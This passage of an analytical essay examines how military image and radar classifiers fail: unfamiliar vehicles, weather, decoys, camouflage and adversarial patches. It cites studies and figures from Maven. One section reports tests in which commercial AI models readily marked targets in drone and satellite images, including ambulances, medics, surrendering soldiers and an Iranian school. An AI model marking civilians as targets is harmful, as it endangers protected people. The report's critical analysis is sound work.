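The AUROC cannot show how many new vehicles would clear a threshold such as 0.95, because it only compares scores with one another. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), an early work on flagging unfamiliar inputs by their top softmax score, addressed this limitation by listing the average scores of wrong answers alongside its results, to show that the score is misleading on its own.

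An average over random choices of vehicle also hides the errors that matter most in law. If a classifier that has never seen a BTR-70 labels it a BTR-60, the type is wrong but both are armoured personnel carriers, whereas labelling a bulldozer a tank could lead to an attack on a building site. The test treats both vehicles simply as unfamiliar, and Inkawhich gives no separate figure for the bulldozer, the closest thing in MSTAR to a tractor.

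Results depend heavily on which vehicles the researchers hold back from training. Lee and Kim trained a network on five MSTAR types and tested it on all ten. The top softmax score separated known from unknown vehicles fairly well when the known types were the howitzer, the infantry fighting vehicle, the scout car and the two personnel carriers. When they swapped the groups and trained on the bulldozer, the two tanks, the truck and the anti-aircraft gun, the scores of known and unknown vehicles overlapped much more.

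The best threshold was nearly the same in both arrangements, so an engineer looking only at the threshold would not have known that it had stopped working well. Lee and Kim had also calculated it from the scores of all the test images, including the unknown vehicles, which nobody can do before a war. It is unclear why the swap mattered so much. Perhaps a network learns finer details when it has to tell a BTR-60 from a BTR-70 than when it has to tell a bulldozer from a truck, although the second group also contained two similar tanks. Whatever the reason, good results against one set of unknown vehicles do not guarantee good results against another.

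### Near and far unfamiliar objects

For a tank classifier, a tractor or an unlisted armoured vehicle is a near case, because it is about the same size as the listed vehicles, has similar metal surfaces and may run on tracks. A house or a tree is a far case. Inkawhich found that near cases were harder to recognise as unfamiliar only for the classifiers trained with outside examples, although they should be harder for any classifier. The table shows how often a familiar vehicle outscored each kind of unfamiliar input, with 25 labelled images per type.

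| Unfamiliar input | Ordinary training | Training with outside examples |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out MSTAR vehicles | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 52.5% | 87.2% |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 68.3% | 97.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |

A figure below 50 percent means the unfamiliar input got the higher score in most pairs. The ordinary classifier scored random noise above a real military vehicle in nearly four out of five pairs, and it did about as badly with handwritten digits. Inkawhich calls this surprising and leaves it for later work. The result is consistent with the proof that a ReLU network's confidence can rise as inputs move away from the training data, but the study did not test that explanation.

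Outside examples almost eliminated the errors on noise and digits, even though they included neither, but improved results on held-out vehicles by only 2.3 percentage points. The held-out vehicles matter more to an army, which will often fly over vehicles that are not on its list. The choice of outside examples probably matters too. Inkawhich's examples included some radar data on civilian vehicles, which may partly explain why the simulated vehicles became so much easier to separate.

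Camus and colleagues trained a detector, a program that finds vehicles in a wide scene without naming their type, on simulated vehicles pasted into real radar backgrounds. Such a detector might learn to find anything pasted in, so they also tested it with a pasted-in simulated house and tree, which it should ignore. They concluded from their tests as a whole that the pasting had not taught the detector this shortcut. However, a detector that ignores a house and a tree may still pick out a harvester.

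Simulation also partly solves the problem of new vehicle types. Camus and colleagues built their simulated vehicles from 3D models available on the internet. One of their earlier classifiers, trained only on simulated images, correctly identified 75 percent of the vehicles in real MSTAR images. An army could therefore add a class for a new enemy vehicle before obtaining any real radar images of it, provided it knew that the vehicle existed and roughly what shape it was. However, 75 percent is well short of what networks trained on real images achieve.

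A low score does not necessarily mean that the vehicle is a new type, either. Inkawhich trained a classifier on radar views from 17 degrees, then compared its scores for held-out vehicles with its scores for known vehicles viewed from 30 degrees. Both groups scored fairly low. Inkawhich concludes that, with this design, no threshold would reject most of the held-out vehicles without also rejecting most of the known ones at the new angle.

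Few public tests from 2025 and 2026 seem to report how highly radar or infrared classifiers score unseen vehicle types. Some recent work on identifying drones does treat unknown types as part of the task, though it uses the drones' radio signals instead of images. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) defines success as naming every known drone correctly and answering "unknown" for every type absent from training.

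*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes each known drone type by the average and spread of its features. It rejects a signal whose distance from the nearest type is more than three standard deviations above that type's average distance. The program then groups the rejected signals, so that a new drone can eventually become a new class. If the distances follow a normal distribution, as the method assumes, the threshold rejects only about one known signal in 700. But the method calculates the threshold from known drones alone, so it doesn't limit how many new drones will be mistaken for known ones.

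### The whaling ship and its harpoon

Low scores can be very useful if the software displays them to someone who has time to look. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German defence electronics company HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives the example of a submarine on a surveillance mission that scans its surroundings with a camera on its mast. The software finds three vessels and labels two of them civilian, but cannot classify the third. A warning appears, and the officer on watch opens a closer view.

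The scenario is imaginary, but its scores come from a real classifier that was given a photograph of a whaling ship. The classifier was a transformer trained on 20 classes of vessel from the Jane's Fighting Ships database. Its highest score was 28 percent for "training ship", described in the white paper as a rather civilian class. "Patrol boat", a military class, came next with 20 percent, and the other 18 classes shared the remaining 52 percent. Both labels were wrong. According to the white paper, the classifier had probably never been trained on images of whaling ships.

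To find out which parts of the picture produced these scores, the team used RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image many times, records how the score for each class changes and turns the results into a heat map. The harpoon at the front of the ship had raised the military score, while the rigging was the main reason for the civilian score. An officer who sees the map and zooms in can recognise the harpoon. In the scenario, the officer concludes that the ship is a fishing boat heading towards the submarine and orders a dive to avoid a collision.

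Like the grain pipe on the invented harvester, the harpoon resembled a weapon and raised the score for a military class. But the whaling ship's scores stayed far below any sensible threshold, so even a score-threshold rule would have left its status in doubt. The long list of classes helped make the uncertainty visible, because a top score as low as 28 percent is impossible with only three classes.

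The team chose this picture to illustrate the idea, and a single picture cannot show how often an unfamiliar vessel would get such low scores. The white paper argues that new vessel types can appear at any time, especially in the military domain, so the system must be able to detect and report its own uncertainty. That requirement is sensible, but in the ImageNet tests by Li and colleagues, most unfamiliar images scored high enough to pass as familiar.

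The officer also had a sharp picture, a zoom and time to use them. Someone with a grainy radar image and a few seconds to decide would get much less out of a heat map. In the white paper's scenario without human control, the software might choose "military" because that score was slightly higher, and countermeasures could follow.

### General-purpose models asked to mark military targets

Commercial vision-language models have trained on far more varied images than a classifier with ten or twenty classes, so fewer objects should be new to them. For *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Vals AI, a San Francisco evaluation company, asked such models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied and often targeted civilians. The tests covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians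 and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

One set of tests used computer-generated battlefield scenes. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, reports nearly 400 simulations and says that Vals meant the scenes to resemble Ukraine. The models had to draw boxes around military targets. A separate NDTV report found that, when given plain requests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 percent of its responses and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 79 percent.

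The models marked soldiers and vehicles as well as civilians, so those percentages are not error rates. But NDTV reports that in frames Vals released, Opus 5.5 also marked medics and ambulances, and boxed 14 civilians in one scene. Some models marked surrendering soldiers too.

Another test used real satellite images of Minab in southern Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. (US missiles reportedly hit the school on 28 February 2026.) The images, from 2024 and 2025, showed a wall between the school and the compound. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, Vals counted the school as marked if a model's box covered the building or its point fell inside the outline. In 32 standard trials per model, Opus 5.5 marked the school 22 times (69 percent), double the highest rate for any other company's model. OpenAI's models never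 marked it.

Thirty-two trials can reveal a large difference between models, but these all concerned one site, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate for schools in general. A model that marked the school 9 percent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of not marking it in 32 trials, so a result of zero does not show that a model would never mark it. OpenAI's result also does not by itself show that its models recognised the building, because a model that declines to mark anything would get the same result.

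How readily a model marks targets can also change a lot between versions. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of its responses to satellite images, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent. A model that marks more objects has more chances to mark a civilian one, even if it recognises objects as well as its predecessor. The Vals results do not separate how readily a model marks targets from how well it recognises objects, and NDTV notes that the researchers did not assess whether the models' choices were correct or complied with the law of armed conflict.

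Vals tested the models' labels, not their confidence scores, so its results cannot show whether a confidence threshold would have caught any of these errors. It tested commercial models, not fielded weapons, and left out the legal checks, targeting procedures and human oversight that a military might add. The simulations also did not establish that any of these models had a part in the real strike. Anthropic told Bloomberg that the examples clearly broke its rules, and that today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

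Models trained on images from across the internet had almost certainly seen ambulances before, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain those boxes. The request may have contributed, since asking a model to find the military targets in a scene suggests that there are some. More varied training data would help a classifier that has never seen a harvester, but it may do little for a model that marks ambulances as targets despite having seen thousands of them.

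## Weather, viewing angle and damaged sensors

A classifier can also fail on a vehicle that its training images covered thoroughly if snow, smoke, a damaged lens or a steeper camera angle changes how the vehicle looks. Accuracy usually falls in such conditions, but an army can plan for that if the confidence scores fall too, because a threshold will then hold back many of the doubtful answers. If the scores stay high, more wrong answers will pass the threshold.

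### How conditions change the image

Snow hides the edges between a tank's hull and its turret. It also brightens the whole scene. Before an image reaches the network, software routinely subtracts the average brightness of the training images from each pixel and divides the result by their standard deviation. If the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, grass with a brightness of 0.35 becomes −0.25, while snow at 0.9 becomes 2.5. A network trained on summer images has rarely received values that high across most of a picture.

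Dust and smoke scatter light, so contrast drops and the faintest edges disappear first. At night the camera collects less light, and random variation makes up more of the signal. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons typically varies by about 100, or 1 percent, but one that collects 25 varies by about 5, or 20 percent. The resulting speckle hides fine texture and adds many small false edges. An infrared camera works in the dark, but it records heat instead of reflected light. Its images are unfamiliar to a network trained on daylight photographs, because a warm engine looks bright and painted markings may disappear.

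Motion blur averages each pixel with its neighbours along the direction of movement. A 21-pixel blur leaves a gun barrel 3 pixels thick with only a seventh of its contrast if the barrel lies across that direction, but nearly all of it if the barrel lies along it. The same tank may therefore be easy or hard to recognise depending on which way the drone is flying.

Other faults add things that were never in the scene. Video links often compress each frame in small square blocks, and heavy compression removes detail inside the blocks and leaves false edges along their borders. People soon ignore a dead pixel, which appears as a dot of constant brightness, but the first layer of an image network typically compares neighbouring pixels, so the dot produces a strong response in every patch that contains it. Jamming can hide weak radar echoes in noise or create false echoes. On a drone's video link,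 it can cause missing blocks and frozen frames.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Justin Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that ocean spray on the lens could sometimes stop an algorithm on a drone boat from tracking a vessel. Maven's first algorithms, which the military tried out in Somalia, assessed each video frame separately, and their detections flickered on and off.

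A steeper viewing angle hides parts of an object and exposes others. An image taken from directly above shows a tank's roof but not its road wheels or side profile. Radar images also change with angle because strong echoes come from corners and from flat plates facing the antenna. Turning a vehicle by a few degrees can move or remove the brightest spots in its radar image.

These changes lower the confidence score only if they narrow the gaps between the highest raw score and the others. Suppose the invented classifier is looking at a real tank, and snow hides enough of it to reduce the raw scores from 6.0 for "tank", 1.8 for "truck" and 1.0 for "howitzer" to 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8. The confidence drops from 0.98 to 0.57, which is appropriate for a poor picture. Now suppose that the few snowy training images mostly showed trucks on winter roads, so a white background raises the "truck" score by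 4, from 1.2 to 5.2. The classifier then labels the tank a truck with a confidence of 0.95.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually summarise the mismatch between confidence and accuracy with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a classifier's answers into groups by confidence score, often 15 of them. For each group they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, ignoring the sign. The ECE is the average of these differences, with larger groups counting for more:

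ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over the groups.

Suppose that in clear weather a classifier's average confidence and accuracy are both 90 percent. With all the answers in a single group, the ECE is zero. In snow, average confidence falls by 10 points to 80 percent, but accuracy falls by 45 points to 45 percent. The gap between them is now 35 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.35.

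An average can hide a larger gap among the highest scores. The same 1,000 answers in snow might divide like this:

| Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with high scores | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| 500 with lower scores | 65% | 40% | 25 points |
| All 1,000 | 80% | 45% | 35 points |

A score-threshold rule set at 0.90 would act only on answers from the first row, half of which are wrong.

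A classifier with a low expected calibration error (ECE) is not necessarily useful. If half the vehicles in an area are trucks, a program that answers "truck, 0.5" every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell trucks from other vehicles. The ECE also does not show whether the scores are too high or too low, so some researchers report the signed difference as well. Calculating it requires correct labels for the test images, which a unit flying in its first snowfall of the war does not have.

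### The 2021 radar study

In *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021) ran such tests on a car radar. The team, from Bosch and the University of Stuttgart, mounted the radar on a test car's front bumper and drove it among seven kinds of stationary object: cars, construction barriers, motorbikes, baby carriages, bicycles, pedestrians and stop signs. They trained ten small convolutional networks on about 192,000 radar samples from one scene and averaged the results.

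They tested the networks on fresh recordings of the same scene, then on a second scene that differed in, for example, layout, driving patterns and car models. Accuracy was 81.7 percent in the familiar scene and 59.4 percent in the new one. The average confidence of wrong answers was similar, at 0.82 in the familiar scene and 0.85 in the new one. The ECE rose from 0.117 to 0.307. If the networks were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average confidence in the new scene was about 0.90, although roughly four in ten answers were wrong.

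Patel and colleagues then corrupted the radar signals at three levels of severity. Average accuracy was 75.85 percent at the mildest level, 51.31 percent at the middle one and 37.33 percent at the most severe. The networks' confidence stayed high throughout, so the calibration error grew with severity. They chose corruptions that a car might encounter, but acknowledged that the simulated versions did not accurately reproduce real ones.

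The last test used five kinds of object that were absent from training, including metal objects, sandbags and concrete blocks, so any class the networks assigned to them would be wrong. A network that spread its confidence evenly across the seven classes would give each about 0.14, but these networks gave very high confidence to their wrong answers. Sandbags and concrete blocks are also common around military positions, though short-range car radar differs greatly from military radar.

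The team tried three corrections that adjust a trained network's scores without retraining it. The first was temperature scaling. The second, I-Max, replaces the scores with a limited set of values chosen to preserve as much information as possible about the correct label. The third uses a Gaussian process, which can learn a more flexible adjustment. The team fitted all three on recordings from the familiar scene.

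| Correction | ECE, familiar scene | ECE, new scene | Average confidence of wrong answers, new scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 0.307 | 0.85 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.064 | 0.224 | 0.74 |
| I-Max | 0.011 | 0.155 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian process | 0.019 | 0.134 | 0.62 |

The corrections also reduced calibration error at every level of corruption, and the Gaussian process considerably lowered confidence on unseen objects. But accuracy in the new scene stayed at about 59 percent, and even with the best correction, ECE there was slightly higher than it had been in the familiar scene without correction. I-Max almost eliminated calibration error in the familiar scene, so an engineer who tested only there would have thought the problem was solved.

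The way engineers split their recordings into training and test sets can also hide the problem. Radar frames recorded milliseconds apart are nearly identical, so if some go into each set, the test results will overstate how well the network will do elsewhere. Military teams with images from only a few flights could easily make the same mistake.

### From ImageNet-C to current networks

The standard test of this kind for ordinary photographs is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies artificial damage such as noise, blur, snow, fog and compression to the ImageNet test pictures, at five levels of severity. In the same year, Ovadia and colleagues compared methods for estimating uncertainty when the test data differ from the training data. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), the comparison showed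 that corrections applied after training fell short, while ensembles, which average the answers of several networks, stayed calibrated.

Hekler and colleagues found that some newer networks, including ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, do better on these tests. They also tested networks on real photographs that differ from the original test set without being artificially damaged. On one such collection, ImageNet-V2, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the three newer networks was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original pictures, while that of three older networks was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

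The newer networks' ECE falls on harder pictures because they start out underconfident and their accuracy then drops faster than their confidence, which closes the gap. The lower ECE therefore does not show that their confidence adjusts properly to the difficulty of the pictures. Suppose a network is 86 percent correct at an average confidence of 77 percent, and harder pictures reduce these figures to 76 and 75 percent. Its calibration gap shrinks from 9 points to 1, although its confidence falls by only 2 points while its accuracy falls by 10.

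Networks for satellite images did much worse in *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of 16 image networks. Most were pretrained on large image collections, and the study trained only a final layer for each task. The table shows their average accuracy on four sets of images.

| Simulated condition | Undamaged images | Severity 3 of 5 | Severity 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 84% | 34% | 15% |
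| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

At the highest severity, cloud covered the entire image, so some loss of accuracy was unavoidable. A network can still assign low confidence to such an image, but almost every network became more overconfident as conditions worsened. Under the heaviest cloud, the ECE ranged from 0.32 for the best network to 0.82 for the worst.

Specialised pretraining made calibration worse in these conditions. On two of the image sets, all the networks received the same three colour channels. On undamaged pictures, the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an ECE of 0.023, compared with 0.024 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Under moderate cloud, the ECE rose to 0.44 for the satellite and aerial group and 0.25 for the other. The features of the satellite networks changed less when the images deteriorated, possibly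 because their pretraining rewarded features that stay the same when the picture is disturbed. Their confidence then stayed steady too, even though the features had lost information about the scene. *Beyond Accuracy* treats this as a hypothesis because its evidence is correlational.

The result should worry anyone choosing a network for military use, because training on overhead images seems the obvious way to prepare a network for them. Buyers would not have found the problem by testing calibration on clear images either, because the 16 networks' ranking on those images had almost no relation to their ranking under moderate cloud.

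Ensembles did not solve the problem, in contrast to the 2019 findings. This may be because the five members of each ensemble were different final layers on top of the same frozen network, so all five used the same damaged features. The predictions of five fully separate networks might have varied more. The Gaussian process that roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud also tripled it on clear images, so it would be a poor choice for a force that flies mostly in good weather.

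Changing how the whole network learns looks more promising. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) tested a training method that steers a network towards features that stay reliable across conditions. The method reduced the ECE on artificially damaged photographs and kept it low at every severity. It also worked on real changes, with an ECE of 2.36 percent on one set of medical images. AugMix, an older method that trains networks on heavily altered pictures, did well on artificial damage but poorly on the real changes, so success with simulated snow is weak evidence that a method will work in real snow.

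### A missile seen from above

The clearest military example of high confidence after a change of conditions comes from a US Air Force test in 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes the test, citing Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. An experimental target-recognition program first used data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

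If Simpson meant that the system's average confidence was 0.90, it exceeded the 25 percent accuracy by 65 points, nearly twice the gap in the snow example. He may instead have meant that nine in ten answers had confidence scores above some threshold. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which change lowered accuracy. Simpson attributed the poor result to training on the wrong data. The right data can be hard to get, since pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle are much scarcer than pictures of pedestrians. The 25 percent figure came from a test, although Military Times later described it as accuracy in real conditions.

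### What the Maven figures measured

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The project later produced the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform built by the software company Palantir. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy drops below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. It attributes the figures to Pentagon data published in a 2024 Bloomberg report.

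*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, describes the 60 and 84 percent figures as test results. They are the shares of objects that Maven and analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps each identified successfully. The summary adds that Maven's training data came largely from deserts and that its success rate dropped in other environments.

Neither account gives the number of images, the kinds of object in the tests, or the analysts' score in bad weather. Without that score, the software's result of below 30 percent is hard to interpret. If analysts scored 35 percent on the same pictures, the weather had hidden most of the objects from them too, but if they still scored 80 percent, the software was mainly at fault.

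A rate of successful identifications also leaves out false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. The review also reports that models' success rates dropped from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

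Some of these failures could be fixed once people noticed them. In an interview for *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that the early software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. US forces gathered more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight, partly on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. But retraining takes time and new labelled images. Until it is done, a unit that relies on the software's confidence scores needs them to fall when the weather worsens.

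The 2024 figures are old for a system under constant development, but no newer overall accuracy figure seems to be public. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that by all accounts the system's performance has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. That assessment measured staffing, and found that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match one that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. A platform can save that much labour without its recognition models becoming more accurate, and CSIS gives no accuracy figure for them.

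The published Maven figures all measure accuracy, and none shows how confident the system was in its answers. If its average confidence in bad weather was 0.30, that roughly matched its accuracy, and operators could have filtered out many of the errors. If it was 0.90, it exceeded the system's accuracy by at least 60 percentage points.

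## Camouflage, decoys and disguise

Camouflage, decoys and disguise are meant to mislead the observer, unlike snow, which falls on both armies' tanks. Camouflage, such as a net, hides an object, so the program usually misses it. A decoy, such as a plywood howitzer, scores high because it has the familiar features the program learned to look for. Disguise makes a military object look civilian. If a fishing boat carries a hidden warhead, a high score for "fishing boat" may be correct about the boat's appearance but dangerously misleading about what the boat is.

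### Camouflage mostly causes misses

Netting breaks up a tank's outline and foliage covers its surface, so a detector scores the tank below its threshold and doesn't mark it. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones for Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. His figure is an estimate, but a manufacturer has little reason to understate what its product can do.

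At close range, a camouflaged vehicle is usually still visible, but its type may be hard to identify. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) used web photographs of seven types of military vehicle under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage, which is meant to work against other sensors as well as ordinary cameras. The difficulty was generally in telling the types apart rather than finding the vehicles, because the covering hid distinguishing details and six of the seven types have a similar barrel, turret, hull and tracks. The seven include the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, which fight on opposite sides in Ukraine, so confusing them could lead to an attack on one's own side.

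Engineers can train programs to find camouflaged objects, but these programs often report one where there is none. *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* (2026) gives false positive rates of 97.4 and 49.3 percent for existing methods, measured on pictures that showed either plain background or an object in full view. A program with similar rates in military use would report hidden vehicles in a large share of empty hedgerows.

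Some camouflage is meant to confuse image-recognition software and doesn't hide anything from people. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* reported that Russian military trucks appeared with vivid zebra stripes in mid-2026. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy said the stripes would affect a network's performance if its training images didn't include them. Russia had earlier laid tyres on the wings of parked bombers. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above with tyres on it.

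Neither account includes a measured drop in accuracy, and the advantage may not last. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL that engineers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint and make them retrain it again. A truck with a swirling pattern had already appeared. Moore made a similar complaint about American systems, saying that if retraining takes six months, the enemy can put something other than tyres on the wings the next day.

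A striped truck looks unusual, so a method that flags unfamiliar images has some chance of catching it. Retraining a network to recognise army trucks in any paint may put civilians at risk, because the network has to rely less on military colours and markings, which are among the few visible differences between army and commercial trucks. Ukrainian drones have attacked trucks on roads that civilians also use. De Cubber warned that a program trained on military buses should not label school buses as military.

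### Why a decoy gets a high score

In an example from HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, a whaling ship scored higher for a military class because of its harpoon, which was not meant to deceive. Decoy makers add such misleading features on purpose. If a network recognises a howitzer by its long barrel, wheels and spread legs, a plywood model can reproduce all three.

Many methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, so they are likely to miss a decoy that closely resembles the real object. They may still flag a crude decoy, such as a flat painted shape seen from the side.

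A classifier calibrated on ordinary test images can still be overconfident about decoys. Britain sends Ukraine 30 decoys for every five real systems, according to a British procurement officer quoted by The Defense Post, a trade news site. If a drone encountered them in that ratio and its classifier labelled every one "air defence launcher" with 0.98 confidence, only 5 of the 35 labels, or 14 percent, would be correct. Engineers could recalibrate the classifier to output 0.14 instead, but it would then output 0.14 for the real launchers too, because it receives nearly the same image in both cases.

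The proportion of decoys on the battlefield surely differs from the proportion in the shipments, and nobody flying the drone knows the battlefield figure. The BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* reports that at least half of some weapon types deployed in Ukraine are imitations. For those types, a classifier that scored real weapons and imitations alike could be right at most half the time.

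Adding a "decoy" class would help only if the image contained a visible difference for the network to learn. The British officer said the decoys are difficult to tell from real equipment even at 25 metres, and a drone's camera is usually much farther away.

### Decoys for cameras, heat sensors and radar

A decoy may need only the right shape and colour to fool an ordinary camera. Ukrainian volunteers build flat-pack plywood copies of the M777 howitzer for about $500 to $600 each, and Russia often attacks them with Lancet drones that cost about $35,000 each. One maker told the BBC that a copy nicknamed Tolya had survived at least 14 Lancets, worth roughly $490,000, and that soldiers repaired it each time with tape and screws. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles* cites a Ukrainian official who told the Washington Post that wooden copies of the HIMARS rocket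 launcher drew at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles in 2022. Russia has also painted silhouettes of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at an air base, beside a real Tu-95.

A wooden gun lacks the warm parts that an infrared camera would show on a real gun that had just fired or moved, so decoy makers add heat. Forces News, a British military news outlet, reports that some inflatable vehicles contain a heat source. Russian volunteers wrap heating wire around uniformed dummies, under the jacket. According to El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026), Chinese firms claim that the inflatable jets and tanks they sell imitate both heat and radio signals, and that their shelters give off heat as if they held equipment. A cold decoy can also work, because a real howitzer that has stood unused all night is cold too.

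Radar decoys often use corners, because three metal plates meeting at right angles send a radar pulse straight back towards its source. For triangular plates, the largest radar cross-section, a measure of how big an object appears to radar, is

σ = 4πa⁴ / (3λ²)

where a is the length of the edges that meet at the corner and λ is the radar's wavelength. With edges of half a metre and a wavelength of 3 centimetres, σ is about 290 square metres, which is the echo of a metal ball some 19 metres across. A single reflector like this can fool a radar that only measures the strength of an echo. Imaging radar of the kind used for MSTAR would show one bright point, so the decoy would need several reflectors laid out in the pattern of a real vehicle.

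Ukraine's air force told the BBC that about half of the drones in Russian attacks are decoys, some made of crude plywood, that look the same on Ukrainian radar as armed Shahed drones. They are meant to overload air defences and draw expensive missiles. One type carries a live camera that helps the attackers locate air defence positions before the drone is destroyed, according to ABC News' *Operation False Target*.

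Ukrainian troops make decoys more convincing by placing them among wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets. An officer told the BBC that a visiting Ukrainian commander mistook one such position for a real one and asked who had ordered the guns there. These surroundings could also help fool a network, since networks in the MSTAR studies relied partly on the ground around a vehicle.

Military sources disagree about how realistic a decoy must be. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that advanced algorithms would immediately discount a plain inflatable F-35, so a decoy must also imitate the activity around a real aircraft. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that cheap attack drones and weapons that recognize targets automatically create a need for "good enough" decoys of medium quality. Both may be right, because an intelligence service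 that watches an airfield for weeks with several sensors can notice that a jet never moves or refuels, while a drone with one camera has only a few seconds to identify its target.

Armies used decoys long before automatic recognition. DW's *War and the long tradition of deception* recounts that Confederate troops in the American Civil War painted logs black to look like cannons. Automatic recognition systems are a new target for such deception, and they may classify the same shape the same way every time.

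Published tests of classifiers against physical decoys are difficult to find, so it is hard to say how much classifier overconfidence adds to a decoy's effect. Reports from Ukraine mostly show that decoys drew fire, without showing whether software or a person chose the target. Most come from makers and officials, who are more likely to hear about a decoy that took a missile than one the enemy ignored. In November 2026 Russian troops were placing uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns on pickup trucks along roads in occupied Ukraine, apparently to distract drones with machine vision. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* notes that there is no reliable data on whether this works.

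### Patches and disguise on uncrewed boats

In the most detailed public study of disguise, *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) considered how a port with shore cameras and radar might recognise an uncrewed boat carrying explosives among ordinary small craft. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, have used such boats against merchant ships in the Red Sea. Some were fishing boats like those that work that coast daily, and some carried dummies that made them look crewed.

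Reifschneider first tested whether an attacker could fool the camera with a patch, a printed pattern designed by computer to mislead a detector. Three detectors were trained on 25,262 vessel images, of which only 261 came from a set of uncrewed attack boats assembled for the study. Without patches, the detectors found 91 to 96 percent of these boats in the shore test images and correctly classified 84 to 96 percent.

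The patch was a square on the lower hull, usually about a third as wide as the shorter side of the box around the boat. Its design depended on how much the attacker knew.

| Attacker's knowledge | Attempts in which the patch hid the boat |
|---|---|
| The exact detector | 18–23% |
| The detector's model family | 18–29% |
| Neither | 5–8% |

Each rate comes from only 33 to 37 images, so small differences between them mean little, and the 29 percent rate does not show that knowing less helped. The most severe glare and spray raised the rate by up to 22 percentage points.

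Hiding the boat from the cameras may not help the attacker much, because radar still tracks it. A port can use a presence check, which raises an alarm whenever radar follows something the cameras do not see. A patch that made the camera report "fishing boat" would be worse for the port, since the camera detection would then match the radar track. Reifschneider also designed patches for this purpose, but none of the 420 configurations tested turned a hostile label into a benign one.

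That result is encouraging, but the 420 attempts reused a few dozen images. If attempts on the same image tend to fail together, the evidence is closer to 35 independent trials, and no successes in 35 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8 percent. In an earlier experiment by Shapira and colleagues, which Reifschneider cites, patches made a detector label cars as buses in over 90 percent of trials. Reifschneider suggests that smaller targets, scarcer training data or different detectors might explain the difference, but did not test these explanations. He concludes that relabelling boats may still be possible.

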